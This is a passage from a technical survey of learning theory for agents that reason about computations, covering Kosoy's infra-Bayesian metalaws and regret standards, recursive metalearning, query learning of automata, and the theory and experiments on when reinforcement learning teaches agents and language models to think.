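$$A = A_0 \times A_1, \qquad O = O_0 \times O_1 .$$

$A_0$ and $O_0$ form the external interface with the world, and $A_1$ and $O_1$ form the internal interface with the envelope.

The space $\Gamma$ contains every conceivable computational universe $y$, which is a list of what every program prints. Only one list is correct, and the others include impossible results, such as a program for adding 2 and 2 that prints 5. The agent has to consider them because it doesn't yet know what the programs print. Kosoy allows some consistency conditions on the lists, but these must be weak enough for learning to remain tractable, so they cannot single out the true list.

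A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, convex meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Under the maximin rule, the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. If the agent in the program-guessing game knows nothing about the program $p$, its credal set contains every distribution over the outputs 0 and 1. Answering 0 then guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. A Bayesian who gives each output probability ½ expects 0.5 from any guess. If the agent knows only that $p$ prints 1 with probability at least 0.7, answering 1 at once guarantees 0.7, which is better than declining for 0.6 but worse than running the program for 0.9.

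A *law* $\Lambda$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set of distributions over destinies, which here are endless histories of actions and observations. An ordinary environment is a law with a single distribution for each policy. A law depends on the whole policy because the world may react to what the agent would have done in other situations, for instance if another player has read its code. The guaranteed value of a policy is

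$$V_\Lambda(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\theta[U],$$

where $U$ is the utility of a destiny, and the regret is $\max_{\pi'} V_\Lambda(\pi') - V_\Lambda(\pi)$. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* starts from environments, regret, traps and learnability in ordinary reinforcement learning and generalises them to this setting.

A *metalaw* also covers the results of programs. It has the form

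$$\Lambda : \Pi \to \square\big(\Gamma \times (A \times O)^\omega\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $(A\times O)^\omega$ is the set of destinies, and $\square$ means "all credal sets over". For the guessing game, a single metalaw can specify that the envelope returns whatever $p$ prints and that the right answer is also whatever $p$ prints, while leaving open which bit that is.

### Three standards for regret

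Kosoy argues that an ordinary law for the external interface is not enough to judge the agent, even if the agent's boundary is drawn around both the core and the envelope so that requests are internal. There are two natural ways to turn a metalaw into an ordinary law, and Kosoy shows that neither sets the same standard as the metalaw.

A theorist can simply delete everything about computation. Let $\mathrm{pr}_{-\Gamma}$ remove the list of results and $\mathrm{pr}_0$ remove the requests and replies. Doing both to every distribution leaves the law

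$$\Lambda_? = (\mathrm{pr}_0\,\mathrm{pr}_{-\Gamma})_* \circ \Lambda .$$

In the guessing game, the only remaining information is that either answer may be right, so the best guaranteed reward is 0.6, which the agent gets by declining. This holds only if the comparison is limited to policies for the external interface. If the policies being compared could also send requests, deleting the record of those requests would not change their rewards, and the best guarantee would still be 0.9.

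Alternatively, the theorist can assume that all results are known. If $\tau^*$ is the true member of $\Gamma$, the law becomes

$$\Lambda_! = \mathrm{pr}_{0*}(\Lambda \mid \tau^*) .$$

Kosoy conditions a credal set on a fact by keeping only the distributions that gave the fact the highest probability and updating each of them by Bayes' rule. If $p$ prints 1, then 1 is the right answer under every remaining distribution, so answering 1 at once guarantees the full reward of 1.

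The table compares each standard with the rewards of two agents, one that always declines and one that always runs the program:

| Standard | Best guarantee per round | Shortfall if the agent declines | Shortfall if it runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation ignored, $\Lambda_?$ | 0.6 | 0 | none (0.3 ahead) |
| The metalaw itself, $\Lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All results known, $\Lambda_!$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

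$\Lambda_?$ is too weak because an agent that never uses its computer can satisfy it. $\Lambda_!$ is infeasible because it brings back the permanent regret of the standard theory. If each program is new and follows no pattern, only an agent that knows the results without computing them could eliminate the gap of 0.1 per round. Kosoy says that requiring low regret for $\Lambda_!$ leads back to agents like AIXI.

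The metalaw's standard also rises when computations follow a pattern. Suppose every program in the game prints 1 exactly when its text has an even number of characters. A hypothesis that includes this regularity guarantees a reward of 1 to an agent that counts the characters and answers at once. To learn a class of metalaws, an agent must achieve low regret for every true hypothesis in the class, not just the vaguest one. If this hypothesis is in the class, the agent has to discover the pattern and stop running the programs.

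Kosoy admits that an ordinary law could in principle express the same demand. Using a very general theorem, theorists can represent many requirements as laws if they use a broader kind of uncertain belief than credal sets. But she thinks these laws would have such an odd form that nobody would guess them without starting from metacognitive agents.

### Results so far

The guarantee in this comparison is worth having, but Kosoy has not shown that a feasible agent can meet it in general. Her group's proofs mostly concern laws for agents without an internal interface. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she reports an analysis of regret for a generalised bandit problem in which hypotheses are credal sets. She also planned to look for a "dimension", a number that measures how hard a class of such hypotheses is to learn. She later added that the group had done better by creating an infra-Bayesian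 decision-estimation theory.

Kosoy announced the paper on that theory in April 2025 and another, on ambiguous online learning, in June 2025. Both papers are about learning with incomplete information in general, not about learning what programs do. In a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for money to hire a third researcher for her small group.

An earlier outside assessment, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, concluded that the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak", but that the theory might be getting closer to the problem. In 2026, researchers implemented an agent that updates credal sets and acts by maximin. In an environment whose probabilities the agent could not determine, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. This suggests that the decision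 rule can be useful, but the experiment did not test beliefs about programs.

### The quoted prior

An agent could hold one set of beliefs about programs and another about the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes deriving the beliefs about the world from those about programs. Its example uses the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs are called terms. If $T$ is the set of all terms, then

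$$\Gamma = 2^{T \times T},$$

so each member of $\Gamma$ specifies, for every pair of terms, whether the two are equivalent under the language's rules of calculation.

Now take a prior $\zeta$ over environments that a program $M$ could sample from if it had an *oracle*, a device that instantly and correctly answers any question about which terms are equivalent. One such prior is the Solomonoff prior without the adjustment that makes its probabilities sum to 1. No real device could be this oracle, but every $y$ in $\Gamma$ has the right form, since it contains an answer to each question. If $M$ uses $y$ as its oracle, it produces a distribution $Z(y)$ over what happens in the world. The agent's credal set $\Theta$ over $\Gamma$ then yields its overall belief,

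$$\Theta \ltimes Z .$$

Each distribution in this belief comes from drawing $y$ from a member of $\Theta$ and then drawing the environment from $Z(y)$. Kosoy describes the agent's beliefs about the world as "inside quotation". The agent has the text of $M$ but may not know what $M$ would produce.

For example, suppose the text of $M$ specifies that with probability 0.7 a lever pays whatever program $p$ prints, and with probability 0.3 it pays whatever program $q$ prints. The agent has run $p$ and received a 1, but knows nothing about $q$. The lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 if $q$ prints 0, and always pays 1 if $q$ prints 1. The agent's probability for a payment therefore lies anywhere between 0.7 and 1. The agent can narrow this range to a single number by running $q$, without pulling the lever.

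Although the agent can never fully describe $\Gamma$'s true member, it may be able to describe the world exactly. If the world is computable, some hypothesis of the form "the world behaves according to program $P$" is correct, and all remaining uncertainty is about what $P$ does. As the agent learns more about computations, it can get closer to the Bayes-optimal policy for $\zeta$, which would otherwise be intractable to find.

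Kosoy's model also gives a simple account of how an agent can change its mind by thinking. The result of a calculation arrives through the internal interface as one more observation. Kosoy suggested that her framework could accommodate *radical probabilism*, the view that a rational agent may revise its beliefs in ways other than updating on an observation. A critic replied that the framework still prescribes one fixed update rule, which radical probabilists consider optional. But the critic agreed that the framework may address uncertainty about logic, which is a major reason for holding the view.

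### Worlds with traps

Kosoy has sketched how a metacognitive agent could deal with traps. Suppose the agent has a prior $\zeta$ that it cannot learn safely, but it can quickly compute $\zeta(h)$, the distribution of the next observation after any history $h$. A prior over a few small MDPs qualifies. Planning is still hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions and two observations per step, there are about $10^{12}$ histories of 20 steps.

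The agent treats each $\zeta(h)$ as a program it can run, and looks for regularities in the results. A hypothesis about these results is called a *metahypothesis*, and in the simplest case it is a small *infra-RDP*. In a regular decision process (RDP), a finite-state machine reads the history, and its current state determines the probabilities of the next observation. An infra-RDP assigns each state a credal set instead of a single probability distribution, so it can summarise a complicated prior in a few states without specifying the details.

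For example, an agent might have to explore a house in which every room has green and red doors. Its prior includes thousands of possible floor plans. In all of them, the agent can get back after going through a green door, but some red doors lock behind it forever. The agent can compute $\zeta(h)$ for many imagined walks to find a short metahypothesis that specifies green doors as safe and leaves the rest of the plan open. It can then explore the real house through the green doors.

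The agent's work divides into two levels. *Metalearning* finds a summary that fits the prior, which may be one infra-RDP or a learnable mixture of several. This resembles reinforcement learning with a simulator. The agent can examine any imagined history, including one that ends in a state it could not leave, so it doesn't have to weigh the value of exploring against the risk. *Metacontrol* uses the summary to look for a nearly optimal policy in the real environment, where the agent must balance exploring with exploiting what it has learned.

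In Kosoy's simplest version, the agent finishes metalearning before it acts. A more realistic agent metalearns while acting, and applies metalearning to its current beliefs instead of its original prior. If it finds a note in the house saying that the red door in the kitchen is safe, a better summary may become available, which it can use from then on. Kosoy calls guarantees of this kind *opportunistic*, meaning that the agent should be able to exploit a useful metahypothesis whenever its current beliefs allow one.

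This idea addresses both difficulties with traps. The agent replaces an intractable planning problem with a coarser one that it can solve, and it learns about the world when it can do so safely. But the guarantee is empty when no useful summary exists. In the heaven and hell example, the agent has no clue which direction leads to heaven, so it still has to choose blindly.

Kosoy presents all this as a simplified model and says only that an efficient metalearning algorithm "probably" exists if every metahypothesis is a small infra-RDP that meets suitable assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a related approach without metacognition, in which the agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe, uses them to discover more, and so on. The theorist then compares the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could discover this way. With a rich prior,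 however, the agent can at best discover approximately which actions are safe.

### Training before acting

In notes on physicalist agents, Kosoy gives a more detailed definition of learning for an agent with three modules. The *Simulator* runs computational experiments, and the *Learner* chooses them. At the end of a training phase, the Learner writes a program for the *Controller*, which then deals with the world in real time. The regret should shrink towards zero as training gets more computing time. As before, the Learner learns about mathematics, which improves its planning under a fixed prior about the physical universe.

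The Learner may have to choose its experiments at random. Suppose it tests a claim about a family of programs on every hundredth member. Under a worst-case hypothesis, the claim could be true for exactly those members and false for the rest. If the Learner chooses members at random instead, it is likely to find an exception unless exceptions are rare.

The definition ignores the side effects of the Simulator's computations, even if the computations matter morally, because an agent that counted these effects could not experiment freely. Kosoy considers the danger limited because the Learner is unlikely to learn how to attack the outside world without observing it during training. This argument applies to attacks during training, but it is no reason to think that harm inside a simulation would be rare.

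The definition also doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt. Any hypothesis that sets a limit on how long such a program runs is false, and no finite amount of computation is guaranteed to be enough to test a hypothesis without a limit.

### Learning how to learn

A metacognitive agent could use what it has learned about programs to learn more efficiently. In a 2023 talk, Kosoy proposed a definition of this ability, *recursive metalearning*, as a formal version of recursive self-improvement.

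Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of hypotheses about computations, each a credal set over $\Gamma$, and let $C(\Theta)$ be the complexity of a hypothesis $\Theta$. For every $\Theta$ there is a prior $\zeta_\Theta$ over its *refinements*, the more specific hypotheses compatible with it. Suppose a family of programs with one-bit outputs is numbered in binary, and $\Theta$ is the hypothesis that each program's output depends only on the last three digits of its number. There are eight possible endings and therefore $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, and $\zeta_\Theta$ might give them equal weight. An agent that exploits $\Theta$ can find the right rule by running eight programs, one for each ending. An agent that merely accepts $\Theta$ might not choose its experiments this way.

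The prior $\zeta_\Theta$ must also have a program that represents it, and the agent may not know what this program would output. Kosoy therefore needs a hypothesis that amounts to "whatever belief program $q$ represents is true" without specifying the belief. In a computational universe $y$, let $y(q)$ be the credal set that $q$ represents. A distribution $\theta$ over $\Gamma$ fits the hypothesis if

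$$\theta \in \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \theta}\big[y(q)\big],$$

which means that $\theta$ is one of the distributions the agent could reach by averaging what $q$ represents over the universes that $\theta$ considers possible. Such a $\theta$ is a *fixed point*, since the averaging can return it unchanged.

Suppose $q$ calculates the probability that another program $p$ prints 1. The agent has run neither program, but it knows that either $p$ prints 1 and $q$ gives a probability of 0.8, or $p$ prints 0 and $q$ gives 0.4. If the agent trusts $q$, its own probability $t$ that $p$ prints 1 must satisfy

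$$t = 0.8\,t + 0.4\,(1-t),$$

so $t = \tfrac23$. The agent can trust $q$ before running it, and in this case there is only one consistent way to do so.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees fixed points for set-valued functions that meet certain continuity and convexity conditions, and Kosoy states that her function meets them. The fixed points also form a closed, convex set, so they are a credal set and can serve as a hypothesis. Applying this construction to the program for $\zeta_\Theta$ gives a metahypothesis $M_\Theta$, which is in effect the hypothesis that $\zeta_\Theta$ is the right prior for further learning.

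An agent is then recursively metalearning if it has a good enough regret bound for the hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$ and if, for every $\Theta$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$M_\Theta \in \mathcal{H}, \qquad C(M_\Theta) \le f\big(C(\Theta)\big),$$

where $f$ grows slowly, like a polynomial. If $\Theta$ has complexity 50 and $f$ squares it, $M_\Theta$ has complexity at most 2,500, which may be within reach. If $f$ were exponential, the limit would be about $10^{15}$, and the agent could learn $\Theta$ without ever learning how to use it.

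The existence of fixed points is a mathematical result, but the rest is a definition, and Kosoy does not present an agent that satisfies it. The strength of the condition also depends on the priors $\zeta_\Theta$, which the theorist has to choose. If each prior put nearly all its weight on refinements that add almost nothing to $\Theta$, the condition would require very little improvement.

### Learning programs by query

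These guarantees require a class of hypotheses that an agent can learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting with finite automata. Many results about learning automata are negative, but some algorithms succeed if the learner can make two kinds of query. It can run the unknown automaton on any input. It can also propose an automaton of its own and, if the proposal is wrong, receive a *counterexample*, an input on which the two automata give different answers. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton.

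For example, a learner might try to identify an automaton that reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is divisible by three, and 0 otherwise. The empty string gives 1, so the learner might begin by proposing an automaton that always outputs 1. The counterexample "1" shows that the automaton needs another state. The learner finds that "1" and "11" both give 0, assumes they lead to the same state, and proposes an automaton that outputs 0 from the first 1 onwards. It then receives the counterexample "111", which gives 1. Adding a 1 changes the output after "11" but not after "1", so the two strings must lead to different states. The learner's next proposal has three states and is correct.

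Running the automaton is not always enough to learn it efficiently. Suppose a combination lock outputs 1 for a single string of 40 binary digits and 0 for everything else. A learner that can only try strings may need about $10^{12}$ attempts. If it can instead propose "always 0" and be given a counterexample, it learns the combination immediately, because the combination is the only counterexample.

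The agent's envelope can run programs but can't supply counterexamples on demand. Kosoy describes two situations in which the agent can still obtain them. In the first, the agent needs to do well only on programs drawn from a known distribution, so it can draw some at random and compare their outputs with its hypothesis. A hypothesis that is wrong for more than 1% of these programs will pass 299 such tests less than 5% of the time. In the lock example, the agent would almost certainly never draw the combination and would accept "always 0", but this mistake would almost never matter because the combination is so unlikely to come up.

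In the other situation, the agent must predict the outputs of a sequence of programs. It can answer according to its current hypothesis, and whenever the answer is wrong, the correct output is a counterexample. The number of mistakes is then polynomial in the number of states. An agent in the guessing game could use this method if it learned the right answer after every round and the programs followed a pattern that a small automaton can describe.

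Kosoy asks whether an agent could use the same method to plan. Suppose its hypothesis about computations implies a simplified version of the prior for which planning is feasible. The agent finds the best policy for the simplified version and tests it on samples from the real prior. If the policy does worse than the hypothesis predicted, the result of some computation must have contradicted the hypothesis. If the agent can find that computation, it has a counterexample to the hypothesis. Whether and when the agent can find it is an open problem.

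A class of small automata may also be too limited. An automaton that counts to a million needs a million states, although one can describe it in a sentence. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend on the length of the description rather than the number of states. She hopes to do this with *string machines*, a language for building automata out of simpler parts, but no one yet knows how well agents can learn them.

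### Whether mathematics runs out

An agent that learns about computations might eventually learn everything worth knowing about them. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can predict the output of every program, so there will always be new results. But the results that remain might be random noise, with no structure to find.

Kosoy first framed the question in terms of information, asking whether one algorithm, given an infinite random sequence, could determine the output of every program. It can if the sequence is the binary expansion of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. Given the first $n$ binary digits of the constant, the algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds up the probabilities of those that halt. Once the total reaches the value of those $n$ digits, any program of at most $n$ bits that is still running will never halt, since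 otherwise the total would eventually exceed the constant.

Kosoy found this answer uninteresting because it ignores how much computation is needed. She later noticed that with the wrong digits the total may never reach its target, so the algorithm is sure to finish only if the digits are correct. She concluded that the question needed a different formulation, perhaps in terms of credal sets.

In the new formulation, let $\Upsilon^*$ be the true member of $\Gamma$. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is true if it contains some distribution from which $\Upsilon^*$ looks like a random draw under a test with limited computing power. The first attempt at defining richness was to call mathematics rich if every true hypothesis has a true refinement that contains at least one more bit of information. This condition holds because no computable hypothesis describes $\Upsilon^*$ completely. But the refinement can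 just add one memorised result to $\Theta$, so the condition doesn't show that there is more structure to discover.

Her second attempt required the refinement to add infinitely many bits. This condition can be interesting for ordinary sequences, such as one whose $n$-th bit depends only on how many times 2 divides $n$. All the odd positions share one value, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on share another, and the same holds for each higher power of 2. A finite automaton can describe any one of these regularities, but no automaton can describe them all if the values follow no computable rule.

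For programs, the second condition is still too easy to meet. Infinitely many programs have the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0; otherwise...", each with a different ending. If $\Theta$ already includes the rule for "if", the agent can settle the output of all of them by memorising just one fact, that 2 + 2 = 4.

Kosoy's third attempt excludes this case by requiring that every true hypothesis $\Theta$ have a true refinement $\Xi$ such that conditioning $\Theta$ on any finite set of observations never produces a refinement of $\Xi$. The agent therefore can't reach $\Xi$ by adding finitely many results to what it already believes. Conditioning on an observation $E$ can mean keeping only the distributions that give $E$ at least some chosen probability or, if every distribution in the set gives $E$ a positive probability, updating each of them by Bayes' rule. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 no longer counts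 as new structure, because $\Theta$ already implies everything that follows from that one result.

Kosoy thinks it very probable that mathematics is rich in this third sense, but she has not proved it.

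## Steps of thought as actions in a Markov decision process

Kosoy's metacognitive agents have an exact standard to meet, but nobody has trained such an agent. Work in deep reinforcement learning takes the simpler approach of adding thinking steps to the actions of an ordinary Markov decision process, and the agent learns through training how to use them. Some of these agents perform very well. The theory of when they learn to think is recent, and one of its first results is that the optimal policy never takes a thinking step.

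### Imagined moves

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives an agent a learned model of its environment, where it can try out moves before it acts. In the main experiments, the agent makes 19 imaginary moves before every real one. The model predicts the next state and the reward for each imaginary move. The agent can then continue from the predicted state or go back to the real one and try something else. It has to go back after five moves in a row, because the model may not be accurate that far ahead.

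The agent also receives a running summary of its search, which includes the average and best predicted return for each move and how often it has tried that move. An agent with its own memory does not need all of this summary. An agent with neither the summary nor a memory failed to learn to plan because it could not recall what it had already imagined.

Imaginary moves earn no reward. If there are $K$ steps for each real move, counting the real move itself, Chung and colleagues discount each step by

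$$\gamma^{1/K},$$

so that all $K$ steps together reduce later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$, just as a single move did before. Thinking therefore costs the agent nothing, though it can't choose to think less either, since $K$ is fixed.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto marked squares, and some mistakes are irreversible. After 50 million frames, the agent solved 94.5% of the levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without imaginary moves. Ten steps per move worked as well as twenty, whereas Monte Carlo tree search, the standard hand-written method, needs about 2,000 simulations to do well. The agent also learned to abandon an imagined sequence of moves once it reached a position it could not undo. On 57 Atari games, imaginary moves raised the median score from 102% to 261% of the human level.

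### Paying for search

Searching a fixed number of imaginary moves wastes computation when the right move is obvious. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) adds an action that ends the search. It also subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every step, which Wang justifies on the grounds that a policy does not record how long a program takes to choose its moves.

The design resembles Kosoy's core and envelope. A small network acts as the core and chooses the next step, while the search tree outside it corresponds to the envelope. The network does a small, fixed amount of computation at each step, so counting steps also accounts for the core's own computation, which Kosoy's model leaves out.

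Wang tested the agent on the knapsack problem, using nine items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag that holds 20 units of weight. The agent adds one item at a time and loses reward if it picks an item that doesn't fit or that it has already used. The best selection has a total value of 1. In two harder versions, finding the best selection also earns a bonus of 1 or 2.

For comparison, Wang trained ordinary Thinker agents with a fixed search of 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 or 19 steps per move, and for each penalty used the length that turned out best. This favours the fixed agents, because a designer would normally have to find the best length by trial and error. The table gives some of the results, with the penalty already subtracted from the reward:

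| Version | Penalty per step | Reward, free to stop | Reward, best fixed search | Steps per move, free to stop | Steps per move, best fixed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 7.9 | 19 |
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |
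| Bonus of 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 2.731 | 9.8 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.008 | 2.108 | 2.389 | 7.3 | 9 |

The agent that could stop did better in 18 of the 23 combinations of version and penalty. It also adapted how much it searched to the problem. With no bonus and a penalty of 0.0005, it did not search before choosing the first item, then searched more as the bag filled. With a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 0.0015, it often searched for the maximum of 20 steps before the first item, since a bad first choice can rule out the best selection.

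The agent did badly when the penalty was very high. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 0.008, it stopped searching early and earned 1.212. It could have earned 1.600 by always searching for nine steps, but it did not learn to do so in training.

With a bonus of 2, a small penalty on search raised the agent's reward from 2.672 to 2.789, even after subtracting the penalty of 0.0005 per step. By the double-counting argument, a penalty can never raise the reward of the *best* policy, but it can apparently lead training to a better one. However, the problems are tiny, and Wang reports averages over several runs without margins of error.

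### The thought Markov decision process

Thinker's agent has a model to consult, so it is easy to see why thinking helps. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask why model-free learning would produce thinking in agents that have no such model, as it seems to have done in language models. This is puzzling because model-free learning adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives, and a thought brings no reward itself and changes nothing outside the agent.

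They add three things to an ordinary MDP. There is a set $\mathcal{T}$ of *thought states*, a set $\mathcal{C}$ of *thought actions*, and a rule $p_{\mathcal{T}}$ that gives the next thought state. The policy now depends on the environment state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$, and at each step it chooses either an ordinary action or a thought:

$$\pi : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{T} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{C}).$$

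Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of environment states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ordinary actions, and $\Delta$ means "probability distributions over". An ordinary action changes only $s$ and may earn a reward, while a thought action changes only $\tau$ and earns a reward of 0. $\tau$ acts like a switch that selects one of several sub-policies.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- A thought always leads to the same next thought state from a given starting point.
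- No reward is negative. Otherwise an agent might think simply to put off a loss. If every action cost 1, the best plan would be to think forever.
- The agent can reach some positive reward from every state. Where it can't, it would be indifferent between thinking and acting.
- A thought takes as long as an action, so both incur the same discount $\gamma$.
- The world waits while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for board games and for writing text, but not for driving.

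Hanna and Corrado mention an alternative to discounting thoughts and actions equally. If a thought takes $1/k$ as long as an action, its discount could be $\gamma^{1/k}$, much as in Thinker.

### Why the best policy never thinks

Suppose an optimal policy did think. It can't think forever, because it would then earn nothing. So after some number $k$ of thoughts it reaches a thought state $\tilde\tau$ and acts, and its value is

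$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau).$$

But a policy can take any action in any thought state. Another policy could therefore start in $\tau$ and immediately behave exactly as the original would from $\tilde\tau$, without the thoughts. It would earn $v(s,\tilde\tau)$, which is more, so the original policy was not optimal.

The proof holds even if thoughts are fast. A thought that took a tenth as long as an action would still reduce the agent's return slightly, so the best policy would still avoid it.

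The program-guessing game gives the same result. The environment state is the text of the program. Suppose an untrained agent is right half the time if it answers at once, and 95% of the time if it has one thought first. Answering at once then earns 0.5 on average, and thinking first earns $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. A fully trained policy answers every program correctly at once and earns 1. This is the standard theory's policy $\pi^*(p) = \text{out}(p)$, and it remains optimal when thoughts are added to the model.

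### Why training chooses thoughts anyway

Training does not jump straight to the best policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse *policy iteration*, an idealised method that underlies most model-free algorithms. It calculates the value $v_\pi$ of the current policy, then changes the policy in every state to whichever action looks best if the current policy takes over afterwards. The value of choosing $x$ is

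$$q_\pi(s,\tau,x) = \begin{cases} r(s,x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s',\tau)\big] & \text{if } x \text{ is an ordinary action,} \\ \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought leading to } \tau'. \end{cases}$$

If the current policy acts in $(s,\tau)$ and the improvement step replaces that action with a thought, then the thought must have beaten every ordinary action, including the current one. So $\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$, and therefore

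$$v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau).$$

Hanna and Corrado's main theorem is that training selects a thought only if the agent would already do better from the thought state it leads to. The thought thus acts as a step of policy improvement in a single state, because it replaces the sub-policy in control with a better one. Chung and colleagues similarly describe planning in Thinker as a learned way to improve on a basic policy. In Hanna and Corrado's model, however, the better sub-policy must already exist when training starts, since a thought does not create it.

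One example is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The initial policy always walks left, away from the reward, in one thought state and always walks right in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch from the first thought state to the second and then walk to the reward. It doesn't turn round in the first thought state, because correcting one step is useless if the old policy walks back on the next. Next to the reward, one correct step is enough, so direct walking becomes worthwhile there first and then spreads back along the corridor. After four rounds, the agent walks directly when it is near the reward and thinks first when it is further away. After ten rounds, it never thinks.

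An exact improvement step would never select thinking in the guessing game. The game ends with one answer, and the step examines each program separately, so it would find that the right answer earns 1 and choose it at once. Training favours thinking only if it adjusts a habit that applies to many programs, such as whether to guess, decline or think, before the agent has learned the individual answers. Guessing then earns 0.5, declining 0.6 and thinking 0.855. A neural network trained on thousands of different programs learns more like this than like the exact improvement step.

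The theorem extends to several thoughts in a row, each of which must lead to a better sub-policy than the one before. The agent should stop when the next improvement is too small to make up for the delay. Suppose a second thought in the game would raise accuracy from 95% to 99%. Answering right after the first thought has an expected reward of 0.95, while thinking again lowers it to $0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$, so the agent should answer. This is the same trade-off as in the value of computation, except that the agent learns the result from reward instead of calculating it.

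All this assumes that the learner knows the exact value of its policy. With real training data, the agent also has to come across the benefit of thinking by chance. Hanna and Corrado consider environments in which the agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal. Suppose the initial policy reaches the goal with probability at least $p_0$ in the first thought state and $p_1$ in the second, and chooses the thought that switches to the second with probability at least $p_c$. If

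$$p_c\,p_1 > p_0,$$

then thinking lowers an upper bound on the *effective horizon*, a measure of how hard an environment is for model-free learning. For example, if the agent reaches the goal 1% of the time without the thought and 50% of the time with it, the condition holds as long as the agent has the thought more than 2% of the time.

### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will teach a language model to reason only if reasoning already helps the model. Hanna and Corrado tested whether it does in eleven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each model had to add five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, in two versions of the task with 1,000 problems each. In the first version, the model had to continue straight after the equals sign. In the second, the prompt also contained the intermediate steps, ending with 20018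 + 6850, so that only one addition remained.

Accuracy improved for every model. It ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the steps and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, went from 0.9% to 95.2%.

These results show that a good thought state is valuable to the models, which is what the theorem requires. They don't show that the models would reach such a state by themselves, because Hanna and Corrado wrote the intermediate steps and made sure they were correct. Hanna and Corrado also didn't go on to train the models by reinforcement learning.

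In one experiment, an agent in a five-by-five grid could move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. It first learned by imitating a player that, at random moments, output A and went to the lower right corner, or output B and went to the upper left. The agent then had to learn a new task by reinforcement, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It received a reward of 1 for completing both parts.

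The agent learned the task much faster than a copy that had the same early training but couldn't output letters. Agents without the early training never learned the task, with or without letters. The faster agent learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. About 15% of its steps were letters, or roughly two in an episode of 14 steps, although an optimal policy would have output none.

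The copy without letters did eventually begin to learn, which surprised Hanna and Corrado. After two or three moves down in a row, its early training made it carry on towards the lower right corner, so those moves worked much like the letter A. The line between thoughts and ordinary actions is less sharp in a trained network than in the definition, because any action that the network remembers can change what it does next.

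Later evidence from language models fits the view that training selects abilities the model already has. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train the models in the mode that skips it. On 90 competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in this mode rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens (words or parts of words). The original model already scored 74% when allowed to reason.

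To find the source of the gain, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the network's internal activity that differs between the two modes. When they reset this part of the trained model to its original values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. They also exaggerated the changes that training had made to the network's weights, which raised accuracy to 72% but never above the original reasoning mode's 74%. The model had apparently learned to switch its old reasoning back on. They tested only one family of models, so the result may not hold for others.

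The same kind of training can also remove thought. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model that answers questions about sound was trained with GRPO, the algorithm Zhu and colleagues used, its responses gradually shrank to very short answers with no reasoning. Hanna and Corrado would expect this of a model whose reasoning did not yet improve its answers, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

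### Thoughts written as text

Hanna and Corrado leave open what thought states are in general. Outside language, they could be the memory of a recurrent network, which feeds its own output back into itself. The agent in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) uses such a memory. It classifies an input by starting with equal probabilities for all labels and revising them step by step.

For a language model the usual answer is the text it has written so far. Part of this text counts as the answer, and the rest, such as the reasoning between two special markers, has no effect on the reward. The reasoning is the thought state, and each new token of it is a thought action. In practice the two parts form a single state, the prompt $x$ followed by every token $y$ up to that point:

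$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t).$$

This is a valid Markov decision process because the state contains everything that affects the future. To do so, the state must keep every earlier thought, so it grows with each new one. Most language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work of these comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length.

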